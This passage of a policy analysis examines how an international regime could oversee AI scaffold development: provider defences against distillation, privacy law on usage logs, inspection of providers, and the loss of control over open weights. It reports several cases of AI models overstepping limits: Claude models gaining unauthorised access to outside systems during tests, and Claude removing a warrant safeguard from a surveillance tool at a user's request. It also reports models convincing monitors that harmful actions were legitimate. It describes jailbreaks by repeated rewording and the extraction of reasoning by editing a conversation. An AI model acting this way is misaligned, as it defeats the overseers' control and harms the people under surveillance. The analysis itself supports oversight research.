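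The defences work in three layers. The first protects Claude's reasoning, which the API returns in encrypted form as a "thinking block" that the customer's software sends back with the next request. Attackers had been able to make Claude reveal the contents by editing the earlier conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains that the API now returns an error if the instructions, tools or messages before a thinking block have changed. For most of the models covered, the rule applies only to API accounts created since 31 August 2026, where Anthropic saw the most abuse. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to all customers, including those on the three cloud platforms.

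The second layer is a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. 许 puts its false-alarm rate below 0.1%. The third layer penalizes repeated attempts. Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that a safeguard blocks if the safeguard's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began.

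Honest developers also run into problems. Many scaffolds shorten a long history, insert reminders or change the list of tools mid-task, and each of these edits can now cause an error. A developer can have the affected thinking blocks removed to get the request through, but Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase output tokens, which the customer pays for. The classifier is a smaller problem. If its rate applies to single requests, it could at worst interrupt about 18% of honest agent runs of 200 requests, as in the previous section's example, and the developer would pay for the blocked requests.

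Anthropic has also said publicly that it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. It admits that companies in the industry often have an incentive not to do this, because distillers are paying customers and defences are expensive. Attackers can also move to whichever provider has the weakest protection. Anthropic had already seen this when Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities. Fable's safeguards degraded the results, so Zhipu's staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American lab's leading model, because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker.

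The reduction of 90 to 99% is Anthropic's own early estimate, and it covers only extraction that the company can detect. It also doesn't measure how well Anthropic vets its customers. Most of the new defences make answers less useful to false customers, whoever they are, so Anthropic could achieve the full reduction without knowing who is behind the accounts.

### A project that needs only one account

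Distillers need volume, which forces them to keep buying accounts. Suppose a project has to run A accounts at once for D days, and the provider closes each account after L days on average. The project will use up roughly

A × D / L

identities. A distiller with 3,500 accounts, running for 60 days and losing each account after five, needs 42,000 of them. If stricter checks raised the price of a usable identity to $200, the distiller would pay $8.4 million. An engineer who is improving a scaffold on one account for ten days needs two identities, for $400. The prices and account lifetimes are invented, but the ratio explains why vetting can hurt a copying campaign badly and barely affect a small project.

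The engineer also leaves much less evidence. In the previous section's rate-limit example, testing one design took 50 runs. At 200 requests per run, that is 10,000 requests, about as many as Alibaba's accounts sent every five minutes at their peak. An analyst would have no coordinated accounts to link, and the requests would be for ordinary software work.

Vetting and account-linking should work better against automated searches than against a skilled engineer with a good idea. The 60-design search in the same example would take 600,000 requests, more than Xiaomi's whole recorded campaign. The search repeats the same tasks, as distillation repeats the same kinds of prompt, so the methods that exposed the labs should also work fairly well here. Finishing the search within two months under the quota in that example would require ten accounts, which would show the same tasks and similar instructions.

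Identity checks triggered by suspicion would often miss the engineer. Anthropic's triggers include resale and use from a forbidden country, and a scaffold builder who works alone in a permitted country does neither. The regime could instead require every API customer to prove their identity before the first request. This would make it harder for a banned engineer to return, unless she used a colleague's name. It would not stop a registered company from building a prohibited scaffold under its real name, because in that case the provider knows who the customer is but has misjudged its work.

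One of the October defences might unintentionally help the regime. Developers whose scaffolds shorten the conversation themselves can avoid errors by using Anthropic's own service, which summarises older messages on the company's servers. The provider's records can then include that step, whereas the analyst in the section on usage logs could not learn from the invented log how a scaffold decides what to keep. On several newer models, a thinking block also works only for the account that created it or a linked account. A project that moves to a new account after a ban can continue, but it loses the earlier reasoning and has to use more tokens. A determined developer can still avoid both changes by dropping the thinking blocks and keeping her own design.

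An international agreement would change the conditions that produced the grey market. The 2026 campaigns crossed a border between rival countries, and the victims could do little beyond closing accounts. Uren notes that Washington had planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist but held back to avoid a confrontation with Beijing. In a coalition led by the United States and China, as in MIRI's draft, the Chinese government could check Chinese identity documents for foreign providers and punish companies that used false ones. It might not be willing to, since American agencies suspect that it tolerated the campaigns.

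If the agreement also let ordinary Chinese customers buy access legally, professors and hobbyists would need transfer stations less, and the remaining traffic would be more suspicious. Part of the market would probably survive, because discounts of 70 to 90% attract customers in any country.

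## The privacy cost of reading usage logs

Anthropic traced the false accounts to Chinese labs by comparing many customers' prompts, payments and timing. Looking for scaffolds would require the same kind of comparison, and nearly all the requests examined would come from people who had done nothing wrong.

### Whose words are in the logs

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. After software had tried to remove names, places and phone numbers, a language model found personal health information in 21.31% of the conversations. It rated 3.62% as a high or extreme privacy risk because of details such as stigmatised illnesses and precise locations. These shares could differ for other users, since people who volunteer their conversations may be less private.

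People also bring legal and financial problems to chatbots. In a pilot in which Anthropic (2026) let outsiders analyse Claude usage without reading any conversations, a Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people handed over tasks that affect others or are hard to undo, most often when they wanted professional guidance. Companies' requests contain other secrets. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists financial records, business plans and proprietary research among the material its customers handle. A coding scaffold routinely sends source code.

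The logs include private information about some people who are not Anthropic's customers. In the dating-app scheme, users told Claude's personas about serious illness and acute distress, and Anthropic received those messages in the studio's API traffic. Chinese labs that fed their own users' conversations into Claude also sent Anthropic the names, email addresses and company data of hundreds of people.

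### Four acts and the law on each

A provider can keep logs, scan them by machine, let its staff read them, or pass them to a government or an international body. Keeping a log exposes it to thieves and courts even if nobody at the company opens it. Scanning affects every customer but usually does little harm unless someone acts on the result. Staff reading affects far fewer customers, but a stranger learns their private information. Passing a log to an outside body can lead to the customer's prosecution, and the provider's promises no longer protect the customer.

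| Act | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping logs | No general federal limit. California bars companies it regulates from keeping personal data longer than reasonably necessary | The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis and a limited period, with stricter conditions for health data |
| Scanning by machine | Federal wiretap law allows it if one party to the communication consents, and the provider is usually a party itself | The GDPR applies as it does to storage, and it restricts purely automated decisions that seriously affect a person |
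| Reading by staff | Mostly a matter of contracts and the provider's promises, which the Federal Trade Commission can enforce. Patient records have extra protection | The GDPR applies again, and the provider must guard against unauthorised access |
| Passing logs on | The Stored Communications Act restricts disclosure of stored messages, and police usually need a warrant for their contents. How far it covers chatbots is unsettled | The provider needs a legal basis, and further safeguards if the recipient is outside the EU or is an international organisation |

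The US Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches binds the government, not companies, but a company that scans logs because a treaty requires it may count as the government's agent. In Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules as government searches, but allowed them without warrants for the sake of rail safety. A court might accept compulsory scans for dangerous scaffolds on similar grounds, although testing railway workers affects far fewer people than scanning every customer's requests.

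European courts have been stricter about blanket retention. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, for between six months and two years. The court objected that the directive covered people with no link to serious crime. Later rulings allow blanket retention for a limited time when a country faces a serious threat to national security. The regime would have to show that such a threat exists, and it would also need the contents of messages.

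### The ChatGPT preservation order

A lawsuit showed in 2025 how parties outside a company can gain a claim on its logs. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for training on its articles, and in May a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output, including conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI called the order an overreach, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. Law360 reports that a district judge upheld the order in June.

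The order ended on 9 October. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI no longer had to preserve conversations marked for deletion from 26 September onwards. It still had to keep earlier data, unless it came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The logs already saved remained accessible in the case, and OpenAI had to keep preserving data from accounts the Times had flagged (Willison, 2025).

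In November Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million logs with identifying details removed. She refused to reconsider in December because OpenAI had not shown that users' privacy was still at risk with those details removed and a protective order in place, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). OpenAI appealed, warning that disclosure would ignore longstanding privacy standards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*.

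Removing identifying details protects privacy less in conversations than in tables of figures, because people describe themselves in the text. *Trust No Bot* (2024) found deeply personal disclosures in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, even though its users didn't need an account.

The people whose deleted conversations OpenAI kept were not parties to the suit. The regime could promise to read logs only to find prohibited projects, but unless its members changed their laws, courts could still demand the logs for other purposes.

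### Zero data retention

Some businesses avoid this risk through a zero data retention contract, under which the provider checks and answers each request but does not keep the text. OpenAI offers this to eligible API customers. Its consumer plans never had it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. The one exception is images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for staff to review because American law requires providers to report such material.

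Under zero data retention, a classifier can still block a dangerous request, since it can work on one exchange at a time, but an analyst cannot compare requests over days or weeks. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who rewords a request, perhaps hundreds of times, until a version gets past the safeguards. A scaffold search would be harder to catch, because each request can look harmless and the provider would not have kept the text that shows the repetition.

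Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a platform that exploited this gap by using a zero-data-retention service to hide the content of its traffic. The platform served dozens of life-science researchers, some connected to military institutions, in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude. A classifier still blocked the request that led to the investigation, but Anthropic probably learned how the platform worked mainly because the platform's developers also used Claude through false accounts outside that service. The operator returned within days of being banned in May, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through companies with zero data retention. Anthropic argues that offering such capabilities safely requires checks on users' institutions and enough retention to notice misuse.

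Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm. When it searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. One researcher had used Claude to write quarterly progress reports for a national programme, deliberately keeping the descriptions of sensitive materials vague. Anthropic says that researchers inadvertently disclose secrets of defensive value this way, and that even governments lack such information. Learning such secrets is a benefit of reading logs, but here it involved a foreign company reading a state programme's internal reports. If that state joined the regime, the members would have to agree on whether inspectors could use secrets they found by accident.

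### Retention rules for the most capable models

Since June 2026 Anthropic has had a separate policy for models whose abilities pose a higher risk. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of them, the newest being Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. By default, the company keeps requests to these models and their answers for at least 30 days and then deletes them, unless a safety investigation or the law requires otherwise. Software scans the stored text, and only a small group of approved staff may read it, for example after an automated flag. The system records each time they do, and they cannot alter the record. Customers with zero data retention can keep that arrangement for Anthropic's other models.

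Banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses found the 30-day data retention rule hard to accept. Anthropic relaxed it in less than three months, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Thirty days is still the default, so the headline overstates the change. Eligible customers may temporarily use the Fable models without retention for their own internal applications, but real-time classifiers still check every request.

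A longer-term arrangement is due to arrive in phases from autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets the customer store the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of activity and sends its warnings to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to provide staff to handle these warnings.

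OpenAI kept zero data retention for its frontier models and announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers. The customer sees the full warning, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity.

These systems suit a bank worried about a stolen key or a dishonest employee. They are less suitable when the customer is the suspect, because a company building a prohibited scaffold would learn from the warning that it had been noticed. OpenAI would at least receive a signal it could act on. For either system to serve the regime, the warning would also have to reach an inspector who could demand the stored log. The provider could keep a cryptographic fingerprint of each request, a short code computed from the text, so that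 the inspector could check whether the customer had changed the log.

A 30-day limit on keeping usage logs protects privacy but also restricts what an investigator can compare. It would cover the ten-day engineering project in the earlier examples. Alibaba's first reported campaign lasted 45 days, so its earliest logs would have been deleted before it ended.

### Summaries of many conversations

Anthropic built Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study how people use Claude without having analysts read their conversations. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details (*Clio*, 2024). The system groups similar summaries, discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and describes the rest. Another model then removes any description that still contains private information.

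Such summaries could show the regime that more customers were building teams of agents, or that AI research was taking up a larger share of requests. They would not show the scaffold in the invented log, because a group of one account is too small to keep. Errors are also hard to find. In the 2026 pilot, badly worded questions sometimes put conversations in misleading categories, and the researchers could not read the original conversations to check.

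When Anthropic uses Clio to catch misuse, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic found unauthorised resellers and networks of automated accounts this way. This version could also help find scaffold searches, but it lacks much of the privacy that made the summaries attractive. It also excluded trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

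*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that even summaries designed to protect privacy can leak medical details from individual conversations. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access.

*Urania* (2025) proposes a similar tool with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Suppose D and D′ are two sets of logs that differ only in one account's records, and M is the program that writes the report. For any possible set of reports S, the strictest form of the guarantee requires

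Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

where a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 1, if a report had a 1% chance of mentioning an agent for training algorithms without the account, adding the account could raise that chance to at most 2.7%. The guarantee that protects an honest customer therefore also hides a prohibited project that uses one account. It becomes much weaker for a project spread over many accounts, since for k accounts the factor is e^(kε), or about 22,000 for ten. Such reports could still reveal a mass copying campaign, but they could not identify a lone engineer.

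### Flags, warrants and sealed processing

A provider could scan each request and store only a flag, such as "repeated testing of agent instructions". If the scanner kept running totals for each account, the flags could point to a scaffold search. But without the original requests, investigators could not check what had triggered a flag or search old traffic for newly recognised signs. The flags themselves can also be damaging. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores facts about users, recorded passing mentions of symptoms as permanent diagnoses. A record of suspected prohibited research could be just as misleading, and much easier to circulate than the conversation behind it.

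Alternatively, a provider could lock the full logs and open one only after a judge approves a warrant. An investigator would see as much of the scaffold as that log contains, and other customers' logs would stay closed. However, a warrant needs grounds for suspicion, which would have to come from a tip, billing records or a machine scan. The warrant would also have to arrive before the log was deleted. American law already allows the government to ask a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days while it seeks a court order.

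A warrant requirement depends on the system that enforces it. Anthropic's September report describes a Claude user who was building a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. At the user's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that compiles a dossier on any phone number. An oversight system that reads usage logs could keep the decryption key with a court, so that changing the provider's software would not be enough to open a log.

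The scan could also run in sealed hardware. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, discusses combining confidential computing with remote attestation, which lets outsiders verify what software a sealed machine is running. The scanner could compare full requests from many accounts and release only its conclusion, so in principle it could detect the same patterns as an analyst who read all the text. Member states could inspect the program to confirm that it searched for nothing else.

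People could no longer examine the evidence, so reviewers would need part of the text or the customer's cooperation to check a warning. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems. Updates would matter particularly to the regime because a new version of the scanner could search for something the regime's members had never agreed to.

### The civil-liberties objection

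Monitoring usage logs means examining everyone's use to find suspects, whereas a warrant normally names a suspect and a reason. People may also be franker with an AI service than in their letters. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), called AI services potentially "one of the most personally sensitive accounts you'll ever have" and compared using them to talking to a doctor or lawyer.

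Usage logs used to be expensive to read, which gave people some protection, but machines have removed nearly all of that expense. Summarising 100,000 conversations with Clio cost $48.81 in 2024. At that rate, a billion chats would cost less than $500,000, although long agent sessions would cost more. A government that had built such a system for one danger could cheaply apply it to other dangers, and the people affected might never find out. MIRI's draft would also let the head of the technical body change the boundary of restricted research immediately, so requests that were lawful when made might later attract suspicion.

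Monitoring could also discourage lawful research. A scientist who studies how agents fail, or who trains a model to read scans, cannot know which request will look like part of a prohibited project. Because prohibited projects are rare, most of the people flagged would be innocent. The Clio paper reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged job applications and programming questions about security and networking. A cautious scientist might leave out details that the model needs, or choose a safer subject. Nobody would count the studies that never began, so this harm might go unnoticed. Scientists in countries that punish dissent would have more to fear, since their own government might belong to the body receiving the flags.

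The companies that resisted Anthropic's 30-day rule provide some evidence for this. They were lawful customers, and the rule strictly limited who could read their data, but many still found it difficult to use the models, mostly because they had legal duties of confidentiality. Their reaction therefore does not show how many individual researchers would be frightened away.

Supporters of monitoring can reply that it need only cover the most capable models, as Anthropic's retention policy already does. Someone with a private question can use an older model or run a small one at home. A targeted rule would also be easier to defend in European courts than one covering every chatbot. But it could still affect many people, since by Anthropic's account Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of users when the government forced its withdrawal.

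The regime could reduce the number further by monitoring only API traffic and coding agents, not ordinary chat apps. This would leave most people's health questions unmonitored and lose little evidence about scaffolds. But some scaffolds run on consumer subscriptions, and the operator of the biology platform switched to such subscriptions after being banned. The regime could treat a subscription as API traffic once software starts sending its requests, which a provider can often detect from the timing alone.

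Restricting monitoring to the newest models has a more serious drawback, because a good scaffold can make an older model perform better on some tasks than a newer model without one. The regime would miss those gains unless it also monitored older models, and doing so would give up much of the privacy that the narrower rule was meant to preserve.

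## Who checks the provider, and which state controls it

Premise 5 is that the provider obeys the regime and reports to it truthfully. Usage logs, bans and retention rules apply to customers, but the provider keeps the records, and its own engineers can use the models without a customer account.

### Use inside the laboratories

An engineer at an AI company can run a model on the company's chips without a customer quota or a bill. The model may also be better than any that customers can buy. On 15 July 2026, the most capable model covered by Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was Model 2, which the company had not released. Safeguards can also be weaker inside the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic handled that many exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its biological-weapons filters were off.

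Anthropic does a growing share of its research with its own models. In September it said that AI "led" 26% of its research and development, though none of the work was fully autonomous, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). In November METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the speedup, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

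That estimate does not separate the effect of scaffolds from other causes, such as better training. But engineers who have the strongest models, plenty of chips and the weights are well placed to find large scaffold gains. Their requests also do not have to go through the API that customers use.

The companies' own rules leave internal use largely open. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" has no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. MIRI's draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) would prohibit much of the research itself and rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. However, an engineer who improves the company's commercial coding agent may be doing permitted work that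 can look as much like prohibited research as a customer's work does.

To close this gap, the regime would need a log that begins at the machines holding the weights. These machines would record any copying of the weights to another machine and every request, whether from a customer, an engineer, a contractor or an automated test, along with the person and project responsible. The engineers who run the machines could not be allowed to switch the log off. Inspectors could directly test the code of the provider's own scaffolds, since the provider has it, which would give them an advantage over an analyst who studies customers.

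Anthropic already keeps very large internal records, but it has had trouble searching them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. A configuration error had connected a supposed simulation to the internet. The company found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth dated from January, but the evidence went unnoticed in the company's files until August, when staff collecting files for METR found a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

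OpenAI's internal monitoring has weaknesses too. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that two outside testers found several new ones in three weeks.

These systems are built to detect models that act against their developers' wishes, while the regime would have to detect employees who ask an obedient model to do prohibited work.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

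A provider earns money from the use that it would have to restrict under the regime. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, the 60-design scaffold search in the rate-limit example would bring in $30,000. The provider could keep such a customer without lying, by spending little on detection. Outsiders would rarely know, because they seldom see how well its monitoring works.

METR has had more access than most outside reviewers. In a review published in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

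In October METR reviewed another of Anthropic's claims, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low as of 15 July. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They did not think Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a higher risk.

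METR based its finding about monitoring on unpublished material. The internal report contained examples of worrying behaviour by models and of how the monitoring had responded. According to 春夏冬, these examples persuaded METR that the monitoring was weaker than the public version of the report suggested, and that models had a better chance of sabotaging safety research in two of the ways Anthropic had considered. Anthropic had also tested how well models could hide their actions, but the test omitted some tactics, such as convincing the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Models later used tactics of this kind in real incidents. METR advised Anthropic to publish four of the withheld items and to have testers attack the whole monitoring system.

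Readers cannot check METR's judgement without the examples. The finding also concerns Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents, so it does not directly show how well the company monitors customers. But an enforcement body that read only the public report would have rated the internal monitoring more highly than METR did.

METR had much deeper access for its November study of research speed, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did so because these confidential details could help rival developers move faster.

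*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

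The public statement may well have been accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close to two the company thought it was. Inspectors under the regime would need the evidence behind a provider's conclusions, and a right to see it that the provider could not withdraw.

### Four ways to check a provider

| Check | What it could catch | What it would miss | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
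| Resident inspectors | Weak monitoring, undeclared internal projects | Whatever staff keep from them | Exists at Anthropic, by voluntary agreement |
| Tamper-evident logs | Entries that someone changed or deleted later | Requests that nobody recorded | The technique exists; using it to let a treaty body check a provider is a proposal |
| Test accounts run by inspectors | Customers whom the provider fails to record or report | Internal use | A proposal, though outsiders have tested internal monitoring |
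| Checks on chips | Large amounts of undeclared computation | Small scaffold projects | A proposal for treaties, though some of the parts exist |

Six METR employees serve as resident inspectors at Anthropic. Since October they have had roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's risk team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety evidence would help malicious users or competitors, so the company shows it to evaluators, who publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic cannot block publication, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic has the final say on what falls into those categories. METR may tell the public how much access it had.

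The inspectors are not allowed to see customer data. This protects customers' privacy, but a treaty inspector working under the same terms could not check the usage logs on which the regime would depend. The inspectors also do not normally see the models' design, because evaluators work with competing companies and might leak it by accident.

Amodei has compared resident evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few people, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed such ties, and its office is in a research centre that also hosts some laboratory staff. It takes no payment from the companies but receives free access to their models.

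A treaty could give inspectors legal authority, which would answer the last of Gyges's objections. Staffing the inspections would be harder. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed the chemical and biological section of an earlier risk report, it received 110 pages of extra material and asked more than 70 further questions over two months. Few people have the expertise for this work, and many of them know each other.

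Inspectors also need something definite to check. Cotra (2026) objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could prove or disprove. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face made a similar point, saying that repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Inspectors under the regime could answer narrower questions, such as whether a log is complete or whether a banned account stayed closed.

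A tamper-evident log would help answer the question about completeness. For each new entry eₙ, software computes a short code

cₙ = H(cₙ₋₁, eₙ)

where H is a public function that turns any text into a code, and cₙ₋₁ is the code from the entry before. If an inspector receives the latest code every hour, the provider cannot later change an entry without changing every code after it, including codes the inspector already has. The codes reveal nothing useful about the requests. But the method protects only what the provider recorded, and a provider could run a second copy of the model with no log.

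Test accounts can help show whether a provider is leaving out customer activity. An inspector would open an account under a false name, run a scaffold search, and check whether the provider reported it and whether the requests appeared in the log. If the search was logged but not reported, the provider's detector might simply have failed, but the provider would have more to explain if the requests were missing from the log. If a provider leaves out a tenth of suspicious accounts at random, 22 tests have about a 90% chance of including at least one that it left out. The provider must not be able to recognise the tests, so inspectors, like the resellers, would have to create believable identities.

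To find a second copy of the model, inspectors could compare the log with the work the chips did. Producing one token takes about 2N operations, where N is the number of weights the model uses for that token. If the chips can perform P operations a second and spend a share u of that capacity on the model, then over t seconds they should handle about

u × P × t / (2N)

tokens. Take an invented facility with 1,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and 30% used, running a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. It should handle about 130 billion tokens a day. Inspectors would not know u exactly, because long and short requests use chips differently. An error of 10% would leave 13 billion tokens unexplained, enough for two of the 60-design searches every day. Chip accounting would therefore be much better at exposing a hidden training run than a hidden scaffold project.

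*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also finds that claims about every use of a model are difficult to verify. The option it considers most promising is to keep the weights at a few monitored sites, with security that even the developer can't bypass. Fitting security devices to all AI chips instead would probably be much harder. No company is known to have secured its weights against its own staff in this way.

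### What rival governments would have to share

A provider is subject to the state where it is based. In June 2026, for example, an American order took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide. In a regime led by the United States and China, each government would have to trust companies under the other's control. Scher and colleagues want each government to be able to verify compliance independently, but they admit that verification may leak sensitive information.

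An American provider's usage logs would contain American companies' source code and business plans, and a Chinese inspector who searched them for scaffolds might read both. Chinese logs would hold similar secrets. The best evidence that somebody has built a prohibited scaffold also shows how to build one, so a government could learn the method by investigating the violation.

The members could divide the work in at least three ways.

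| Arrangement | What others learn | Who can switch access off | How someone could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| National providers report totals | Very little beyond the numbers | The home government | The provider and its government agree on false numbers |
| Joint inspection on site | Inspectors may see logs, code and internal projects | The home government | The provider moves secret work to an undeclared site, or an inspector spies |
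| An international host | The host's staff can see every member's use | The host, and in practice the state where its machines stand | A developer keeps a copy of the weights, or the host's staff leak one |

Under national reporting, each government would inspect its own providers and tell the others how many tokens they served, accounts they flagged and projects they stopped. This would keep secrets within each country. But if China reported that it had stopped 12 projects, the United States could not tell whether there had been 12 or 100. If a government handed over the hourly codes of a tamper-evident log, it could not rewrite its records after an accusation, but someone from the other side would still have to see the entries to verify the report.

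Joint inspection would allow that, and it could build on the American and Chinese inspections of approved training runs already in MIRI's draft. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows two methods from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Tamper-evident cameras could show whether anyone moved chips or interfered with monitoring equipment, and inspectors could check a data centre against its declared design to look for hidden rooms with undeclared chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends that countries build AI data centres away from other computing and from sensitive military sites, which can also limit what inspectors learn about unrelated work.

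The inspectors could check the logs themselves with a sealed scanner like the one in the previous section, if they agreed in advance on who could read the text that triggered a warning. The home government could still expel the inspectors or cut off foreign customers, but the other members would notice that immediately, whereas falsified totals could go unnoticed for years.

An international host would deal best with the laboratories' own use, because a developer's staff would have to send requests like anyone else. It would also be the hardest to set up, since companies would have to hand over their most valuable property. Its machines would still be in some country, whose government could seize them or cut the power. The members could encrypt the weights so that the model starts only with both an American and a Chinese key, but then either government could shut everyone out. If either key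 were enough, neither government could stop the other from running the model on seized machines.

Countries other than the United States and China would have little say under any of these arrangements. MIRI's draft begins with an executive council of those two countries, although others could join later. India or France could lose access in a quarrel between the United States and China, so some governments would want their own weights.

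Joint inspection seems the most realistic of the three, because it leaves the weights with their owners and still lets each side check for itself. The inspectors would need wider access than METR has at Anthropic, including to customers' logs, and the company would have much more reason to distrust them. Even then, they could examine only the sites they knew about, and an engineer who had copied the weights could carry on somewhere else.

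## What is lost when weights are released or leaked

Premise 6 is that no equally capable copy of the model runs elsewhere. It fails for one person if an engineer secretly copies the weights, and for everyone with suitable hardware if a company publishes them.

### After the download

Suppose the engineer who was improving a scaffold on a single account downloads an open-weight model instead and runs it on her own chips. Her requests now stay on her own machines, so no provider logs them. Her only rate limit is the speed of her hardware. Nobody asks for her name, and a ban from a provider has no effect here.

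Someone who downloads the weights also doesn't have to run any classifiers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists monitoring, user bans and withdrawal among the options that a developer permanently loses by releasing weights. The model's training to refuse harmful requests does come with the download, but a user can often remove it. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, AISI's testers got it to comply without removing that training, by asking again a few times.

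The ability to withdraw a model is the hardest loss to make up for. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off for everyone and later restore it. Moonshot could not do the same with Kimi K3, its open-weight model from July, because it does not know where all the copies are and cannot switch them off.

A licence still applies after the weights are downloaded, and a company with an address and assets has good reason to obey it. But the developer can enforce it only against people it can find and sue. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a chatbot for military use on an early version of Meta's Llama. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not stop the copy from running.

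### The best free model sets a floor

Losing control of a weak model hardly matters to the oversight regime. The regime depends on how the hosted model compares with the best model people can get without the provider, when each has the best scaffold anyone can build for it.

Let P(m, s) be the performance of model m with scaffold s on some task. Let H be the hosted model, and F the set of models in free circulation that a builder can run. Hosted access restrains scaffold gain on that task only if

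(highest P(H, s) over all s) > (highest P(m, s) over all s and all m in F)

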